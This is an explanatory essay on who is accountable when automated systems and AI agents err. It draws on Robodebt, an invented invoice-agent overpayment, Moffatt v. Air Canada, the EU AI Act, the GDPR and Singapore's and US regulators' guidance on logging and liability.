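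The Robodebt software would have made the same mistake every time, so it would have scored perfectly on consistency, but anyone who knew how the calculation worked could see the fault. Tribunals saw it, and Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* reports that the scheme continued despite numerous decisions rejecting income averaging.

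The government set up a royal commission, a public inquiry that can summon witnesses. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Albanese quoted the commission's 2023 report, which called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". According to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, the commission considered the removal of "the human element" a key factor in the harm. It recommended a national body to monitor and audit automated decisions in government.

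The commission had far more trouble finding out why officials had adopted and kept the rule. The government handed over more than 958,000 documents, and 115 witnesses gave evidence, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme explains that it had so little direct evidence that it had to rely on emails, briefs and other documents. A company therefore needs to record who approved a rule and who received warnings about it, as well as what the software did.

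### What the record of one decision has to hold

An agent's mistake can come from the model, the instructions, the memory, a tool, the input or the person who approved the action, and it often comes from several of these at once, so there may be no faulty line of code to find.

Suppose the invoice company paid the €8,320 for 200 chairs, including €320 for delivery that nobody had agreed to. The buyer notices in July. To find the cause, someone needs a record of this kind:

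| Item | Entry for invoice 88213 | Fault it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The provider's exact version name and the settings | A new version that behaves differently |
| Instructions | Version 14, which tells the agent to ask the buyer about any charge that is not on the order | A missing or ambiguous rule |
| Memory | Version 52, and the notes that the program gave the model, including "Purchasing accepts delivery charges from this supplier" | A note that is outdated or too broad |
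| Input | The email and invoice as they arrived, and the text and images that the model received | A misread total or a planted instruction |
| Tool calls | Each request with its full reply and time: the order, the receipt for 200 chairs, and a search of the buyer's messages with no results | A broken tool or old data |
| Permissions | The agent's login and the limits in force that day | Rights that the agent did not need |
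| Approval | The clerk's name, the screen the clerk saw, and the nine seconds between opening and approving the request | A careless review or a misleading form |
| Outcome | €8,320 sent on 20 May; complaint from the buyer on 3 July | Harm that nobody noticed for weeks |

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by Singapore's information and media regulator, IMDA, recommends logging across all of an agent's components and recording whether the agent acted independently or on behalf of a particular person. If the invoice agent works for both purchasing and accounts, the company can use this record to determine which department should have set its limits.

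The program that runs the model should write the record, and the agent's login should not have permission to change it. The record can also include the model's written reasoning, although this may not give the real cause of an action.

In this invented case, the record shows three faults. The search tool returned an empty list instead of an error when the mail server was down on 20 May. The memory held a note that the agent had written after a buyer accepted one delivery charge in February. The clerk approved the payment even though the screen said "Buyer's approval: not found".

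The buyer had never approved the charge, so a working search would also have found nothing, and the broken search didn't cause the overpayment. To test whether the note did, a developer can run the case repeatedly in the test system, with and without the note, giving the agent the tool replies from the record. If the agent requests the payment in 16 of 20 runs with the note and in one of 20 without it, the note made a large difference. The clerk could still have stopped the payment, and the company could have required someone to approve the note before the agent used it.

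There are at least three accurate descriptions of the cause, and each points to a different party. The model turned one buyer's answer into a general rule, the company let it save that rule, and a clerk missed the warning.

### Why a second run may not repeat the error

If a developer runs the case again, the agent may not repeat the mistake. Its choices vary between runs, the provider may have withdrawn the version that made the mistake, and the company's own systems have changed. The ledger now lists invoice 88213 as paid, so an agent working on live data will stop at the duplicate check and never reach the delivery charge.

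A correct second run is poor evidence that the agent was not at fault, because rare mistakes take many runs to show up. If the agent makes a certain mistake in 5 per cent of runs, the developer would need 59 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

Investigators should start by reading the stored steps, which don't change between readings. New runs are useful for comparisons, such as the one with and without the note, but only if the record holds the tools' full replies. A log entry such as "order retrieved" doesn't contain enough detail to repeat the case.

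The company also has to decide how long to keep these records. The EU's minimum for high-risk systems, described below, is six months. In the earlier example of the warehouse move, a clerk made the misleading correction at the beginning of March and an accountant found the damage in September. If the company deleted log entries after six months, the one that explained the damage might already have been gone. Tax law in many countries requires companies to keep invoices for years, and it makes sense to keep the record of a payment as long as the invoice. But emails in the record can contain personal data, so the company should restrict who may read them and delete what it no longer needs.

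### Who answers to whom

Several organisations may have had a hand in one wrong payment. IMDA divides them into model developers, platform providers, suppliers of tools, suppliers of the finished system, deployers and end users, and notes that one organisation can have several of these roles. For the invoice company, the main relationships look like this:

| Party | What it controls | To whom it normally answers |
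|---|---|---|
| Deployer | The task, the permissions, the memory and the review | The people and companies its payments and messages affect, its auditors and its regulators |
| Supplier of the agent | The program around the model and its standard tools | The deployer, under their contract |
| Model developer | The model's training and when versions change | Whoever buys access to the model, often the supplier and not the deployer |
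| Employee | Individual approvals and corrections | The employer |

The person harmed usually has no contract with the supplier or the model developer, and may not know who they are. That person claims against the deployer first. The deployer can then try to recover the money from its supplier, and the supplier from the model developer.

The clerk is the easiest person to blame because the clerk's name is next to the approval in the record. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone" because a person with little real control absorbs the blame for a failure of the whole system, as part of a car absorbs an impact. If the company gave the clerk 800 invoices to review and half the time needed, a nine-second review reflects the workload as much as the clerk.

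A company can reduce such disputes by assigning duties before anything goes wrong. IMDA describes how PwC Singapore did this for agents that draft internal reports. The owner of the use case is accountable for the decision to use agents and for adequate human oversight. A risk team advises on controls, the developers watch for changes in the model, and the users check each draft. At the invoice company, the head of accounts might own the use case, and someone would also have to be responsible for the agent's memory.

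### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known ruling on a company's responsibility for what its software tells people comes from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page stating that the airline did not grant the discount after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied for the discount within days. Air Canada admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but refused the refund.

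To prove negligent misrepresentation in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), Moffatt had to show a duty of care, a false or misleading statement, negligence in making it, reasonable reliance on it, and a resulting loss. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for all the information on it. Customers did not have to check one part of the site against another.

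Rivers never calls the chatbot AI in the decision. Rivers notes that Air Canada gave no information about the chatbot's nature, and describes a chatbot only as an automated system that responds to a person's input. Many later accounts were less careful. For example, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Sookman, 2024), a lawyer's commentary, refers to an "AI chatbot". The conversation took place almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and someone at the airline may well have written the reply in advance.

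Rivers could decide the case without knowing why the chatbot's answer was wrong, but Air Canada would have needed that information for its defence. The airline offered no evidence of how it checked the chatbot's answers and didn't produce the contract terms it relied on. A deployer with good records could at least try to show that it had taken reasonable care.

The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. The damages should have been C$20 higher, because Rivers added the two original fares up to C$1,630.36 instead of C$1,640.36 and made another C$10 error in calculating the reduced fare to Toronto. A good record lets anyone find such errors, as this decision does by listing every fare, charge and tax.

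In an email to other legal scholars titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) described the ruling as a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned a consumer, whereas the invoice company's agent writes to businesses. If the agent promises to pay a supplier by Friday, the supplier would still have to show that it reasonably relied on the promise and lost money by doing so, for example by shipping more goods.

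### Later rulings and the question of the programmer

Sookman sees Moffatt as a small step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. In one such case, *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), trading programs had exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price, and Singapore's Court of Appeal had to decide whose knowledge counted. It looked at what the programmer had known and intended. This works for a script because a person wrote every rule. But nobody wrote the step that an agent chose by itself on 20 May, so no programmer's intentions would resolve a dispute about it.

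Two weeks after Moffatt, the regional court in Kiel, Germany, ruled that an information service couldn't avoid responsibility by arguing that no person had taken part in the automated process. The service's software had wrongly announced that a company faced deletion from the commercial register for lack of assets.

In the American case *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant sued the supplier of screening software that many employers use, alleging discrimination. In July 2024, a federal judge in California let the applicant pursue the claim that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, in the legal sense of someone who acts for another. A central reason was the applicant's allegation that the software took part in deciding whom to reject, rather than just rigidly applying the employers' criteria. The judge had to assume that the applicant's allegations were true, so the ruling doesn't establish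 that Workday discriminated against anyone. But the reasoning suggests that a supplier takes on more responsibility as its software makes more of the decision.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, keeps its strictest duties for "high-risk" systems. Article 12 requires such a system to log events automatically throughout its life. Under Articles 19 and 26, the provider (the organisation that develops the system or markets it under its own name) and the deployer must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 14 requires a design that lets people understand the system's limits, override it and stop it. The article also mentions automation bias.

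Article 26 adds duties for deployers. They must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They must also monitor the system and, if they find a serious risk, suspend it and inform the provider. Employers must tell workers before using such a system at their workplace.

None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts. Systems already in use by then fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. It is unclear how this applies to an agent that learns, because a new note in its memory can change what it does with hundreds of invoices but is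 hard to call a change of design.

Annex III covers uses such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It doesn't cover paying suppliers, so the invoice agent is probably not high-risk. But if the company used an AI system to rate its clerks by how many errors they catch, that system could be high-risk, because Annex III includes monitoring and evaluating workers. Article 6(3) exempts some systems with narrow or preparatory tasks, but their providers still have to register them, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes.

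One duty does apply to the invoice agent. Since August 2026, providers have had to design AI systems that deal directly with people to inform them that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. A company that builds its own agent is the provider, so the agent's emails to suppliers should include this disclosure.

The Act mostly doesn't cover scripts, because its introduction excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. Robodebt's averaging would therefore probably not have counted as AI, even though decisions on public benefits are on the Act's high-risk list.

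### Automated decisions about people

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers both scripts and agents. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

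Article 22 can still apply when a person makes the final decision. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. SCHUFA calculated a score for how likely someone was to repay a loan, and a bank decided whether to lend. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise Article 22 would not have protected the applicant, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision and the bank's decision would not have been automated.

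Most of the invoice company's suppliers are companies, which the GDPR does not protect, but some will be freelancers. If the agent wrongly marks a freelancer's invoices as fraudulent and a clerk confirms this in nine seconds, the freelancer could argue that the agent made the decision and that losing a month's income is a significant effect. The SCHUFA ruling supports this argument, though it concerned two separate organisations rather than a clerk and an agent in the same one.

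In February 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court added that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles an organisation actually applied to their data, and that a complicated formula isn't enough. For an agent, such an explanation is hard to provide without a record of the individual case.

### Product liability for software that learns

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products that come onto the market from 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they weren't negligent, and it counts software, including AI, as a product.

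For an agent with a memory, the most important change limits the defence that a defect did not exist when the manufacturer sold the product. Under the old rules, a manufacturer could usually escape liability by showing this. Under the new directive, the defence fails if the defect comes from software, updates or missing security updates within the manufacturer's control. When judging whether a product is defective, a court must also consider the effect of the product's ability to keep learning. According to the directive's introduction, a manufacturer who designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour remains liable for any harm that behaviour causes.

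It also lets courts order a manufacturer to disclose evidence and presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. A claimant who faces excessive technical difficulty in proving a defect or its link to the harm may need to show only that the defect or link is likely.

The invoice company couldn't claim under the directive. Only individuals can, and only for death, injury, damage to property or the loss of data that they don't use for work. The directive doesn't cover a wrong payment, which is a purely financial loss, so the company has to rely on its contract with the supplier.

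### Guidance in Singapore and for American banks

MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a government announcement from January, presents Singapore's framework as the first comprehensive guide of its kind. The current version dates from 20 May. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that following the framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

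IMDA's framework is particularly useful for agents bought from a supplier. IMDA advises deployers to check whether their contracts cover security, performance and data protection, and to ask for logs of tool calls and a separate identity for each agent. If a supplier can't provide these, the deployer should consider another product or give the agent less to do.

American banks have had guidance on "model risk", the risk of losses from faulty quantitative models, since 2011. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced it with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The new text covers neither scripted robots nor agents, because it excludes ordinary rule-based software as well as generative and agentic AI, which it calls "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks don't face criticism merely for failing to follow the guidance, and it leaves them to choose suitable controls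 for anything it doesn't cover. Its advice that banks validate a vendor's model and keep monitoring the results, even if the vendor keeps the code secret, would suit agents well.

*Bulletin 2026-13* (2026) from the OCC, which regulates national banks, announced plans to ask for information on banks' use of agentic AI. In the autumn, the OCC (2026) published a framework for its examiners, which calls AI "Super Intelligence", the current administration's term. The framework bases the strength of controls on the consequences of a failure rather than on how advanced the technology is. A simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. By this standard, the invoice company's payment script deserves closer attention than a language model that writes notes on exceptions.

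State regulators supervise about 79 per cent of US banks. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the regulators' umbrella group has published the questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. A bank that can't produce a decision record may therefore have to explain why to examiners before anyone sues it.

### Should developers share the responsibility?

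Singapore's framework, the Air Canada ruling and the American guidance all place responsibility first on the organisation that uses the software. This makes sense because that organisation chooses the task, grants the permissions and earns the benefit. Only it knows details such as the fact that a certain supplier has never charged for delivery. Affected people also have one clear place to complain. A model developer can't foresee every use of a general model, and if it had to pay for the harm from all of them, it might forbid useful ones along with dangerous ones.

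The case for sharing responsibility between deployers and the model's provider is that deployers can't inspect the model's training or stop the provider from withdrawing a version. And if many companies use the same model, they all inherit its faults.

Economists who study law have long argued that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Suppose 500 companies use the same model to process invoices, and a fault in it causes ten wrong payments a month at each company, at $400 apiece. Together they lose $2 million a month. If each company could catch the errors with an extra check costing $1,000 a month, they would spend $500,000 a month in total. If the developer could remove the fault once for $200,000, it should, but it has little financial reason to do so if the companies bear the whole loss. The invoice company is better placed to fix a permission that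 is too broad, because it can withdraw the permission in minutes, while the developer doesn't know that it exists.

This suggests dividing responsibility by cause, with the deployer answering for permissions, memory and review, and the developer for faults in the model. But the cause can be hard to prove. In the case of invoice 88213, the company would have to show that the model was at fault for turning one answer into a general rule, and the developer would reply that the company should never have let the agent save rules unchecked. The European Commission proposed a directive in 2022 that would have made some claims about AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

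The European Union's AI Act requires companies to share some information about high-risk systems. The provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its model and tools must agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs. If a company turns an existing system into a high-risk one, the original provider must disclose its known limitations and failure modes, unless it had clearly ruled out such a use. Companies can now be fined for breaching either duty. These rules help companies comply with the Act, but they don't determine who pays for a loss.

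For ordinary office agents, the contract determines the supplier's liability. Software suppliers often limit it to the fees of the past year. The agent costs $105 a month for handling exceptions, so the limit would be $1,260, or about three wrong payments of $400. A small customer is unlikely to negotiate a much higher limit. It may have more success with terms that cost the supplier less: notice before the model changes, full logs of every tool call, and access to the old version for a few months to rerun disputed cases.

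The deployer should compensate the affected person first and resolve any dispute with its supplier afterwards, whatever their contract provides. If an agent wrongly rejects a freelancer's invoice, the freelancer shouldn't have to wait for three companies to agree on whether the model, the agent's memory or a clerk was to blame.
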